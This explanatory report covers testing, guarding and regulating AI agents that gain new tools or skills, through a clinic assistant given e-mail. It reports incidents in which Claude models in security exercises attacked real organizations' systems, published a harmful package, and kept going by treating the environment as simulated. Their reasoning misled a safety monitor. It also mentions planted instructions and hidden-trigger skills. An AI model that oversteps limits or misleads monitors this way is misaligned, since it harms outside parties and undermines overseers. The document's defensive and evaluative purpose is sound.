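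Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for the company that developed GURU, report that switching off the rules lowered one score from 98% to 85%. The score measured how well computer-generated grids captured the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's surface, though they call the drop a fall in compliance. The test used 312 aircraft surfaces and an earlier grid generator. It shows that the rules improved the grids, not that they prevented dangerous or unethical actions. Switching off either of two learned components lowered the score more, by 23 percentage points for one and 18 for the other.

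### Small sets of fixed functions

Engineers can give an agent only a few narrow functions instead of checking how it uses a general tool. For example, the clinic could replace e-mail with a function that sends an appointment reminder. The assistant would choose the appointment, and the function would look up that patient's address and insert the date and time into a fixed message. The assistant could not enter another address or add text. An engineer could test or verify this small program without predicting what the model will do.

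Such limits reduce what the agent can do. In *AutoTailor*, Cao, Szekeres and Faisal (2026) measured this loss on 106 tasks from a test website. Their system turned recordings of web browsing into 1,283 functions, removed duplicates and less useful functions, and adjusted the set to the tasks until 33 remained.

| What the agent could use | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| The 33 functions only | 60.1% |
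| Open-ended browsing only | 87.5% |
| The functions, with open-ended browsing when they were not enough | 90.6% |

Restricting the agent to the functions lowered its success rate by about 27 percentage points compared with open-ended browsing. The loss could be larger on new tasks, because Cao and colleagues tested the set of functions on the same 106 tasks they had used to adjust it.

The combination in the last row completed the most tasks and was about 29% faster than browsing alone. But it does not restrict the agent, which can still do anything that open-ended browsing allows. Cao and colleagues were trying to improve speed and cost, and their filters selected functions for usefulness, not safety. Their system can also add functions when users' tasks repeatedly fail. In a safety-critical setting, somebody would have to check each addition, both alone and together with the existing functions.

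### Should the guard learn too?

A guard is a separate model that checks whether an agent's actions are safe. If it is never updated, it may miss a danger that arises from a new ability. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) updates the protective software from experience while the agent's main model stays the same. After each task, the system updates its written safety instructions, memories, skills and permission rules. It retrains the guard less often, with a heavier penalty for missing a danger than for raising a false alarm.

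They tested the system on a sequence of 1,024 tasks from two safety benchmarks:

| Protection | Tasks with an unsafe outcome | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| Fixed rules and a fixed guard | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Rules that learn and a fixed guard | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| Rules and a guard that both learn | 14.0% | 76.1% |

Most of the improvement over fixed protection came from updating the written rules. The guard was retrained only after the first 512 tasks, so these figures understate how much retraining contributed later. In the second half, retraining reduced unsafe outcomes by a further 7.8 percentage points. The agent also completed far more tasks, so learning did not make the system safer simply by blocking more work.

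The experiment gave the system official feedback after every task, which a real workplace may not provide. If the clinic's assistant sent a letter to the wrong patient and nobody noticed, the guard would learn nothing, or would learn that the letter was acceptable. Even with perfect feedback, the guard can learn from a new kind of harm only after it has happened once.

Retraining can also make a guard worse in some respects. On one separate benchmark, the share of unsafe cases it detected rose from 72.8% to 75.5%, but the share of safe cases it recognized fell from 89.6% to 88.4%. The change was small, but earlier test results no longer describe the guard's behavior exactly. The updates to the written rules are more worrying because they can change what the agent is allowed to do.

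One solution is to let the protection learn in a trial, then freeze it and test it before use. When Cheng and colleagues did this with 300 further tasks, the rate of unsafe outcomes was 7.7%, compared with 24.3% for a fixed guard without the learned rules. The clinic could also keep a core of fixed prohibitions and let the system only add to them. Added prohibitions can only remove possible sequences of actions, so an earlier proof of a safety property would still hold if it covered every choice the model might make. But the added prohibitions could block messages that patients need.

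### The clinic's e-mail under each design

Suppose the clinic tries four arrangements separately. The governor allows e-mail only to the registered addresses of patients and staff. Isolation prevents a session from sending anything after it has opened a record. The approval rule requires staff to read every message. The fourth replaces e-mail with the fixed reminder function.

| What could go wrong | Governor | Isolation | Staff approval | Reminder function |
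|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction tells the assistant to send a file to a stranger | Blocks it | Blocks it | Works if the reader notices the address | Cannot send a file |
| One patient's letter goes to another patient | Allows it | Blocks it | Works if the reader compares the names | Cannot send a letter |
| A patient receives a mistaken diagnosis | Allows it | Blocks it if the diagnosis comes from a record | Works if the reader knows the case | Cannot send a diagnosis |
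| A family reads a reminder in a shared inbox | Allows it | Allows it if the reminder uses only the calendar | Probably allows it | Allows it |
| An urgent result goes unreported | Cannot make the assistant send it | Prevents the assistant from sending it | Delays it until somebody approves it | Cannot send it |

Isolation and the reminder function prevent most of the disclosures, but they also prevent the urgent report. Staff approval could catch every mistaken letter if staff read carefully enough, but it effectively restores the signature the clinic required before it added e-mail, so it loses much of the time e-mail was supposed to save.

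It would work better to combine the two, using the fixed function for reminders and keeping the signature for all other letters. Staff would then have fewer messages to read. For urgent results, the clinic could add a second fixed function that sends the doctor on call a message to log in, without the result or the patient's name. The assistant might still fail to use this function, so the laboratory's system should trigger it directly.

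Some harm would remain. A tired staff member could sign a letter that gives the wrong diagnosis. Even if a reminder went to the address the patient gave, a relative who shared that inbox could learn from it that someone in the family was seeing a doctor.

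## How should an extended agent be tested?

Whatever limits the clinic sets on e-mail, it still has to test the assistant's own conduct. For a single extension, a sensible order of work is:

1. Check which abilities the extended assistant really has.
2. Test the e-mail function by itself, without the model.
3. Run the old safety tests on the assistant with and without e-mail.
4. Test e-mail together with the assistant's other abilities.
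5. Write new cases about right and wrong uses of e-mail.
6. Release e-mail to a few users first and watch what happens.

### Checking what the agent can actually do

A test result applies to the configuration actually tested, which may not be the one the testers intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases of this. In each, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden information as a security exercise. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open, and the models broke into real organizations' systems. One model published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed.

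The earliest incident happened in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor its partner knew of the open connection until July, when Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs. That review missed some runs with internet access, so the January incident came to light only in August. The exercises were supposed to be safe because the models could not reach anyone outside, but nobody had adequately checked this.

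In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had received false information about their surroundings. By September it had changed its view, concluding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Sealing the environment would have prevented the incidents but left this conduct undiscovered. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed it because none of the security exercises combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution.

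Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and to monitor runs as they happen. Testers are also asked to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about what the model can reach. An instruction still applies if the configuration is wrong.

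The clinic therefore needs to do more than read the assistant's list of functions. An engineer should try to get a harmless message out of the building by every route, including calendar invitations and scripts as well as e-mail. The engineer should also confirm that e-mail works when it is supposed to. If somebody had accidentally disconnected it, the assistant would disclose nothing during the tests and appear safe.

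### Testing the new function alone

The next step needs no language model. Engineers can check that the e-mail function writes only to the address it receives, attaches only the file named in the call, and does not send a letter twice after a lost connection. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026), a system that builds libraries of scientific skills, applies similar checks. It admits a skill only after testing whether the skill runs as declared, works on any special infrastructure it needs, and, when live resources are unavailable or expensive, handles artificial inputs correctly. A skill that passes these tests works properly, but an agent can still use it to do harm.

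The clinic will want an artificial mail server for the later steps too, so that a failed test doesn't disclose a real record. The server should be realistic, because a model may behave differently when it treats its surroundings as a simulation. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 31%. In all of those runs, the model's written reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way, so Anthropic is unsure how well the rates predict real-world behavior.

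### Running the same cases before and after

The clinic should repeat all the safety tests it had before it added e-mail, including those that have nothing to do with e-mail. In ordinary software, engineers can often work out which tests a change affects and run only those. But *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of one company's changing agent, notes that a change to a language-model agent does not directly show which test questions it affects.

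Running the same cases on both versions makes a change easier to detect, because some cases are much harder than others and pairing removes that difference. In an invented example, the clinic has 400 cases. The assistant fails 20 of them without e-mail and 32 with it. Those totals are compatible with very different results:

| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed both times | 18 | 5 |
| Failed only without e-mail | 2 | 15 |
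| Failed only with e-mail | 14 | 27 |
| Chance of a split at least this uneven if e-mail made no difference | 0.4% | about 9% |

The last row comes from McNemar's test, which ignores cases with the same outcome both times. If e-mail made no difference, each remaining case would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. In result A, 16 cases changed and only two of them improved, so the probability is

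$$2\times\frac{\binom{16}{0}+\binom{16}{1}+\binom{16}{2}}{2^{16}}=\frac{274}{65{,}536}\approx 0.004$$

Result A is strong evidence that adding e-mail made the assistant worse. Result B is much weaker evidence, even though failures rose by the same amount. Either way, somebody should read the newly failed cases, because one leaked record is more serious than a dozen clumsy letters.

Language models can give different answers to the same request, so one run per case can't show whether a particular case got worse or merely came out differently. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), which used McNemar's test to compare software-repair agents, repeated some of its runs for this reason. With $r$ runs of case $i$ on each version, the clinic can calculate the average difference

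$$D_i=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{\ell=1}^{r}\big(Y^{\text{with}}_{i\ell}-Y^{\text{without}}_{i\ell}\big)$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If a case fails in four of ten runs with e-mail and one of ten without, $D_i$ is 0.3.

The clinic should run both versions during the same period. The model's provider may have changed the model since last year, so comparing new results with last year's could mix the effect of that change with the effect of the extension. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, simulated tests of useless skills against an outdated stored baseline. Every decision rule they tried accepted the useless skills between 65% and 99% of the time.

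*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts for tests that compare two versions of an agent: pass, fail and inconclusive. The third matters for safety because a test that finds no significant difference may have had too few runs to detect one. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in one scenario's pass rate takes about 100 runs, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. That is about right for an agent that nearly always passes, but too few for one that passes about half the time. By the usual formula for comparing two unpaired samples, detecting a fall from 98% to 88% takes about 107 runs of each version, while detecting a fall from 55% to 45% takes about 424.

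Bhardwaj also proposes saving money by analyzing recordings of the agent's past work instead of running it again. But recordings from before the extension can't show how the assistant uses e-mail, because it didn't have e-mail then.

### How much a clean test result proves

If an agent fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, its chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

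$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 trials and no failures, $p$ could still be about 1%. At 100 e-mails a day, that would be about one wrong e-mail a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the clinic would need 29,956 trials without a failure. One failure in the original 300 would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

Bhardwaj's own experiments cost about three cents a run, so 30,000 trials at that rate would cost roughly $900. A complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15 by Bhardwaj's figures, which would bring the total to between $150,000 and $450,000.

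The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the same kind of work the agent will do. Ten requests, each worded 30 ways, are not 300 independent trials, because if one wording fails to expose a weakness, the other 29 may fail to expose it too. The bound also doesn't hold against an attacker, because someone who finds the one request in a million that makes the assistant disclose a record can send it every day.

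### Testing combinations

Passing the old tests with one extension added says little about how that extension will work with others. An agent with fifty extensions has

$$\binom{50}{2}=1{,}225\ \text{pairs}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\binom{50}{3}=19{,}600\ \text{triples}$$

With 50 extensions, testing every pair 300 times would take 367,500 runs, and testing every triple 300 times would take 5.88 million. Adding one more extension creates 50 new pairs and 1,225 new triples. A scan of the extensions' abilities, like SkillReact's, can suggest which pairs to test first.

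Engineers can also test many pairs at once by switching groups of extensions on and off. For any two extensions there are four possible settings: both on, both off, only the first on, and only the second on. Nine configurations are enough to include all four settings for every pair among the fifty:

1. In the first configuration, switch everything off. This covers "both off" for every pair.
2. For each extension, choose a different set of five from the other eight configurations, and switch it on in those five. There are $\binom{8}{5}=56$ such sets, enough for fifty extensions.
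3. Any two sets of five chosen from eight must overlap, so every pair is on together at least twice.
4. Two different sets of the same size can't contain each other, so each extension is also on at least once while the other is off.

Testing triples of extensions takes more configurations but is still feasible. If engineers tossed a coin to turn each extension on or off, 113 configurations would have a more than 95% chance of including every on-off setting of every triple.

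Testing with extensions switched off matters because one extension can hide a fault in another. If a mail filter blocks all messages to strangers, the clinic will not discover that the assistant tries to send them until somebody switches the filter off.

Testing every configuration can still miss some of the agent's behavior within each one. The assistant might have access to both records and e-mail but spend the whole test booking appointments. Testers still have to write tasks that give it a reason to use the two together, and run those tasks many times. Even 300 runs in each of the nine configurations would total 2,700, spread across all the pairs. Some harms also depend on the order of actions or on a note the agent saved earlier, and a list of which extensions are on doesn't include either. If a test fails, the cause may be hard to find, because each of the eight mixed configurations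 has about 31 extensions switched on, which form about 465 pairs.

### Writing moral test cases

Old tests can't cover the choices that a new ability creates. With e-mail, the assistant may have to decide what to do when a daughter asks for her father's results and says he agreed, or when an urgent result arrives and the only working address is a shared inbox. A model that refuses an improper request in text may still carry it out with a tool, so the clinic has to give the assistant the e-mail tool during testing and see what it does.

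Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, in *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, propose a way to generate such cases automatically. Their framework treats the agent as a closed box that receives information and returns actions, and it works in a cycle:

1. A generator searches for scenarios in which ethical principles conflict, or in which the agent's choice would quickly reveal a violation.
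2. The tester runs the agent on these scenarios.
3. An analyzer compares the agent's actions with an ethical model and gives each a pass or a fail.
4. People with a stake in the decisions review a selection of these verdicts and mark the ones they disagree with.
5. A learning component adjusts the ethical model to fit their objections, and the cycle starts again.

The cycle ends when the reviewers accept the verdicts, even if the agent still fails many of the tests. Reviewers with different values can each develop their own model and base their discussion on the disputed cases.

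Akintunde and colleagues provide templates for three kinds of ethical model. One scores actions according to duties, another scores the consequences of a series of actions, and the third compares the agent's behavior with that of an imagined exemplary agent. In the duty-based version, the agent passes if its action $a$ scores nearly as well as the best available action $a^*$:

$$\text{Obj}(a^*)-\text{Obj}(a)\le\varepsilon$$

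Their example is a self-driving car with an ambulance behind it. Blocking the ambulance scores −1, damaging another car −0.5 and hitting a person −2. If the car can make way only by scraping another vehicle, scraping it is the best action, with a score of −0.5. A car that blocks the ambulance instead scores 0.5 lower and fails if the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is less than 0.5. If the car can make way only by hitting a pedestrian, blocking the ambulance is the best action, and a car that does so passes.

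The scores apply to a fixed set of actions, so a new action has no score until somebody assigns one. A single score for sending e-mail would make little sense, because it would cover both sending a reminder and sending a stranger a medical file. The clinic would first have to divide "send" into many actions, one for each kind of message.

Akintunde and colleagues suggest checking relations between cases when nobody can write a complete model. The clinic could run the daughter's request twice, once with her father's written consent on file and once without, and expect the assistant's answer to change. It could then change only her surname and expect the answer to stay the same. These checks are easy to write for a new function, and they don't require people to agree on a numerical value for privacy.

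The framework is an initial proposal, and the paper reports no experiments. Akintunde and colleagues planned to try it first on simulated self-driving cars. They have not shown that generated scenarios reveal more faults than cases written by an experienced nurse or driver, or that reviewers eventually run out of objections. They also have not tried it on an agent that acts through language.

### Tests for admitting skills

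Registries that distribute skills have to test many of them, and authors can keep resubmitting. Chettupalli and Dingari designed an admission test for this setting. The registry records a digital fingerprint of the submitted skill, then generates the test tasks using a random number that did not exist when the skill was submitted, so the author can't tailor the skill to the tasks. An agent attempts each task with and without the skill, which gives a difference $D_i$ between −1 and 1, where a positive number now means that the skill helped.

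The registry wants to stop as soon as the evidence is good enough, but ordinary statistical tests go wrong when somebody keeps checking them. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, a standard test repeated after every task admitted useless skills between 20.0% and 34.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. They use a betting test instead. In a simplified version, the registry starts with one unit of imaginary money, and after $n$ tasks it has

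$$K_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1+\frac{D_i}{4}\Big)$$

The registry admits the skill if the money ever reaches 20 units. Bets on a useless skill have no expected profit, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone checks the total. A skill that turned failure into success every time would reach 20 units after 14 tasks, because $1.25^{14}\approx 22.7$.

The exam also needs a safeguard against repeated submissions. In a version without one, a useless skill submitted 20 times got through 42.4% of the time. When the registry divided its permitted error among the attempts, the figure fell to 2.4%. In live trials with Claude Haiku 5.5, two skills that the researchers had written to be helpful passed the exam, after 28 and 52 tasks. A skill that contained the answers to public examples failed.

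This exam measures usefulness rather than safety, so a useful skill with a hidden harmful purpose would pass. A registry could count harmful actions instead of successes, but it would have to show that the skill does not increase harm by more than a small margin. Showing this for rare harms would take thousands of tasks, and a skill with a hidden trigger might behave well in all of them. Testing usefulness still helps, because a skill that does nothing is not worth any risk. Chettupalli and Dingari cite a benchmark, SWE-Skills-Bench, in which 92 of 98 skills showed no significant effect.

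Other admission tests are much smaller. The system in *Teaching the Harness* (2026) tries each candidate skill on up to four tasks, compares the results with those of an agent that has no skills, and admits the skill if the estimated benefit is positive. It also records whether the skill interferes with up to two tasks of other kinds, but this does not affect the decision. The researchers test complete libraries separately afterwards. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, points out that systems that check for lost performance after a change detect losses only on the tasks they use for checking.

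A skill can also cause trouble before an agent runs it or long after its admission. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) uses 327 real skills to test five points in a skill's life: admission to a repository, the search that finds skills for a request, the agent's choice among them, execution, and updates. The agent chooses from descriptions and requested permissions without seeing the skill's actual steps, so a harmful skill might be chosen because of an invented recommendation. The execution tests include chains of skills that are harmless individually. The update tests compare the new version with the old one to find added permissions, different tools, new dependencies, and altered instructions behind an unchanged description. Updated skills have to go through admission again. The paper reports weaknesses at several of these points besides execution.

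### Releasing the extension in stages

Even thorough tests will miss some situations that arise with real patients. The clinic can limit the damage by introducing the assistant's e-mail ability in stages. In the first stage, the assistant writes each e-mail and chooses the recipient, but a staff member decides whether to send it. This approval resembles the old signature, except that the clinic now records how often staff change the address or the contents. In the second stage, the assistant sends reminders for one doctor's patients without approval. The clinic extends this to other doctors and kinds of message only if the results remain good.

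A short trial will probably miss a rare fault. If the assistant sends one e-mail in 1,000 to the wrong person and the trial covers 500 e-mails, the chance of seeing even one mistake is

$$1-0.999^{500}\approx 39\%$$

Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 e-mails, or 60 working days at 50 a day. Even then, somebody has to notice the mistake. A patient who receives another patient's reminder may delete it, so the clinic should check a random sample of sent messages against its records rather than wait for complaints.

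An automatic monitor can check every message, but the agent's own explanations may mislead the monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. The clinic's monitor should therefore check each message at least once using only the message and its recipient.

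Results from daily use are also hard to interpret. If complaints fall after the clinic adds a letter-writing skill, the skill may have helped, or the assistant may have used it mainly for easy letters. *Learning by Doing* (2026), which describes a system that learns skills from past work, states that only a controlled evaluation can estimate a skill's causal effect. The clinic could run one by switching the skill on for a random half of suitable letters.

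If the assistant keeps notes, the clinic has to continue monitoring it after the last stage, because an agent that learns can behave steadily for a long time and then decline suddenly. The clinic can rerun a fixed set of cases every week on a copy of the assistant with its current notes. Before the first stage, the clinic should also decide which events would lead it to withdraw the assistant's access to e-mail, and test the switch that does so.

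## When should a new ability need fresh approval?

The clinic can decide when to test its assistant again. For products such as medical devices and cars, regulators also have a say, and they have three main ways to deal with change. They can approve one fixed version and require a new application for every important change. They can approve a plan that lists future changes and explains how the maker will check each one. Or they can grant provisional approval that lasts only while the maker keeps its evidence up to date.

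Fixed approval is the easiest to interpret because the product in use is the one the regulator examined. It suits agents poorly because their active skills often change within a week and they can write new ones during a session. A change plan removes the approval delay for changes the maker can describe in advance. Provisional approval can also cover what the maker did not foresee, but only if somebody notices it in time.

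### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan with their application to sell a device. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in it without a new application for each. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), explains how to write these plans for devices that use AI. A statute authorizes the plans, but the guidance itself creates no legally enforceable duties, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes.

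A plan has three parts. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, goes through them as they stood in an earlier final version from December 2024:

1. The description of modifications lists a "limited number" of changes, the performance the device should reach after each one, and whether the update will happen automatically or by hand.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. The test data should be independent of the training data and come from several sites.
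3. The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change, discusses benefits and risks, and considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

A hypothetical company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays and plans to extend it to images from a second brand of scanner. The description of the change names the scanner and the required accuracy. Under the protocol, the company must test the software on images from several hospitals. If the software misses the required accuracy and the company cannot fix the problem, the company records the failure and does not release the change.

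Planned changes generally must stay within the device's intended use. A manufacturer that departs from its plan without authorization risks having the FDA treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure. Changing the plan also requires prior authorization. The August 2025 guidance also covers when a modification still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

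The impact assessment requires the manufacturer to consider planned changes together as well as separately, which addresses the weakness of standalone vetting. This is one reason to keep the list short. If a manufacturer can make or omit each of five changes, the device has $2^5=32$ possible versions. With 20 optional changes, it has more than a million.

### Changes that nobody listed

The clinic's vendor could have listed e-mail in a plan, but not a skill that a stranger would publish the following year or a procedure that the assistant would work out from its own experience. A plan could instead describe a class of extensions, such as "any skill that only reads letter templates and passes these tests". That might work for a narrow class, but a class as broad as "any skill that passes a scanner" would not be specific enough to test in advance.

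An agent that changes itself can fit such a plan if its designers restrict what it may change. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes an agent for credit decisions that can revise only its harness, the instructions and software around the model. In one set of experiments, it could alter only preset parameters, and the harness's text stayed between 151 and 253 characters in every run. A reviewer can examine those limits before the agent starts learning, but they would also prevent it from acquiring a new tool.

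A plan for one product can also miss effects on others. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) imagines a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates the risk of surgery, and its score influences the second system's advice on anaesthetic doses and the third's threshold for alarms on the ward. Those alarms feed into the fourth system's decisions about beds. The first vendor retrains its system on data from more recent patients, as its approved plan allows, and the scores become more accurate for elderly people. But the anaesthetic and alarm systems may now receive scores outside the range their vendors tested, so the alarm system could get worse even though nobody had changed it.

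### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires approval of a fixed system but makes an exception for planned changes. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components of some regulated products and systems for listed purposes such as screening job applicants. The provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must first carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

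A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that such a change produces a legally "new" system, which needs a new assessment. Schnurr points to the EU's general guidance on product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. For an agent, the hard part is deciding which aspects are unaffected, as with technical re-verification.

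The Act's *Recital 128* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes in how such a system performs its functions don't need fresh approval if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. Like the FDA's plan, the exception covers only learning that somebody anticipated.

### Does a new tool or skill count?

The definition does not require retraining, so adding a tool or skill can be a substantial modification even if the model's weights stay the same. Schnurr proposes that official guidance should list external tools, new data sources, agent scaffolding and revised system prompts among the changes that may affect compliance. Even if the guidance did so, a new tool would count as a substantial modification only if it met the legal test.

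Suppose a company uses a high-risk agent to rank job applicants. A tool that saves the ranking as a spreadsheet would probably change nothing legally relevant. A tool that searches applicants' social media could affect accuracy and bias, so it would probably require a new assessment unless the provider had already covered it. A tool that sends rejections before anyone in HR has read them might leave the ranking unchanged but weaken human oversight. *Update Opacity* (2026) sorts changes by their legal relevance and includes changes to oversight among those that can trigger reassessment.

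Because foreseen changes are exempt, a provider has a reason to define the first assessment broadly. But a statement that "the agent may receive further tools" gives an assessor nothing to test. The provider would have to say what the tools can do, which data they can access and what limits will remain.

Many small changes can also add up to a large one. Schnurr wants routine updates to remain exempt so that providers aren't discouraged from improving their systems. He suggests periodic reviews of whether a series of updates has become substantial. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels research centre, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which could all benefit from a lenient rule. Periodic reviews are still a good idea for agents that learn, because their conduct can decline without any single important change.

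Many agents have no initial assessment to compare a new ability against. A company may buy a general-purpose assistant for all its staff, and the assistant may gradually start comparing job applicants without anyone deciding to use it for recruitment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would partly close this gap. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose would include those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft also covers agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

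These guidelines are not binding, and in May 2026 the Commission was still preparing separate ones on who is responsible for modified systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter view of agents that change as they run, concluding that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider cannot trace how its behavior drifts. On that reading, an agent that rewrites its own skills needs at least a complete record of the versions it has used.

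### When changing a model makes someone its provider

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, the company's duties cover only its own modification.

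The threshold for models measures how much training a change involves rather than what the change does. Connecting a tool or installing a skill involves no training, so it can never reach the threshold. This limitation matters less than it may seem, because a company that stays below the threshold can still become the provider of a high-risk system.

The threshold applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that when the original developer trains its model further, the result remains the same model however much computation the training takes. The developer must still keep its documentation up to date. The European Commission also notes that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk. This designation brings further duties.

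### The dates

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. The rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

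A system already in service on the relevant date generally comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a new tool could bring an older system under them. This gives vendors an incentive to add abilities before that date, and perhaps to hold back improvements after it. Systems for public authorities must comply by a final deadline even if they don't change, which the European Commission gives as 2 August 2030.

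*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* reports that US banking regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from the new guidance they issued on 17 April 2026. The regulators also announced that they would request information about how banks use these kinds of AI.

### How car makers update software

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires approval of both a vehicle and the manufacturer's process for updating it. An authority audits the process and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must record which other systems depend on the updated one and whether the update adds or changes functions compared with the approved vehicle. If the update affects an approved characteristic, such as braking, the manufacturer must return to the authority.

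This procedure would handle a new tool better than a threshold based on training, because the manufacturer has to look for new functions regardless of how it created them. It also allows minor updates without a separate application. But it relies on one manufacturer knowing all the relevant software in the car. An agent's vendor could do the same only if it controlled which tools and skills its customers installed.

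### When AI developers test again

AI developers also have voluntary policies on when to repeat safety evaluations, mostly for severe risks such as a model helping someone build biological weapons. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. Signs of this included a fourfold increase in effective computation, a measure that also accounts for better training methods, and six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities. Better tools could contribute to those six months of improvements, but a single new tool alone did not trigger an assessment.

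The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dealt with extensions more directly. It covered agentic systems that substantially advanced what AI could do, and significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model, including significant new features, if those changes meant that earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applied. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, from July 2025, goes further by including access to additional tools among the changes that may require a developer to update its report on a model.

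These commitments bind the model's developer, who may never learn what a customer has connected. If the clinic installs a skill from a public registry, none of the three documents requires anyone to test the assistant again. Developers also revise their policies, so the 2025 triggers may have changed by the time a customer adds a tool.

### Approval that can expire

Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, propose linking the claims in a safety case to measurements that developers keep up to date. If a measurement crosses a limit, or a change to the system undermines an assumption, software identifies the affected parts of the argument and somebody reviews them. They demonstrate the method on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. A dynamic safety case for the clinic's assistant might contain these entries:

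| Claim | Evidence | When the evidence expires |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot send records out of the building | A test of every outgoing route | Someone adds a tool, script or connection |
| It refuses improper requests for records | Tests of the complete assistant | The model, tools, skills or notes change |
| Reminders reach the right patients | A weekly sample of sent messages | A week passes without a sample, or the sample contains an error |

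The first entry would expire on the day the administrator connected e-mail, and the clinic would know immediately which part of its case had failed. The second entry is harder to manage because an assistant's notes may change every hour. The clinic would need a quick check for ordinary notes and could test their combined effect in its weekly retest.

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2023), by Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, applies a similar idea to approval. Certifiers would approve particular uses in particular settings, then widen or narrow the approval as they learned more. The clinic's staged release of e-mail follows this pattern.

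Both proposals depend on somebody measuring the right thing, and none of the evidence in the table would show that a family shares an inbox. An expired claim also needs a consequence, such as switching off e-mail until a named person has reviewed the claim. Otherwise the clinic can keep operating without valid evidence, and the proposals will only have made its records more detailed.

### Who answers for harm?

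An extended agent may combine one company's model, another's software, a skill written by a stranger and settings chosen by the user. Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then give the new one the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr finds no direct duty on the modifier to tell the original provider about the change, so the company that knows the software best may be unaware of it.

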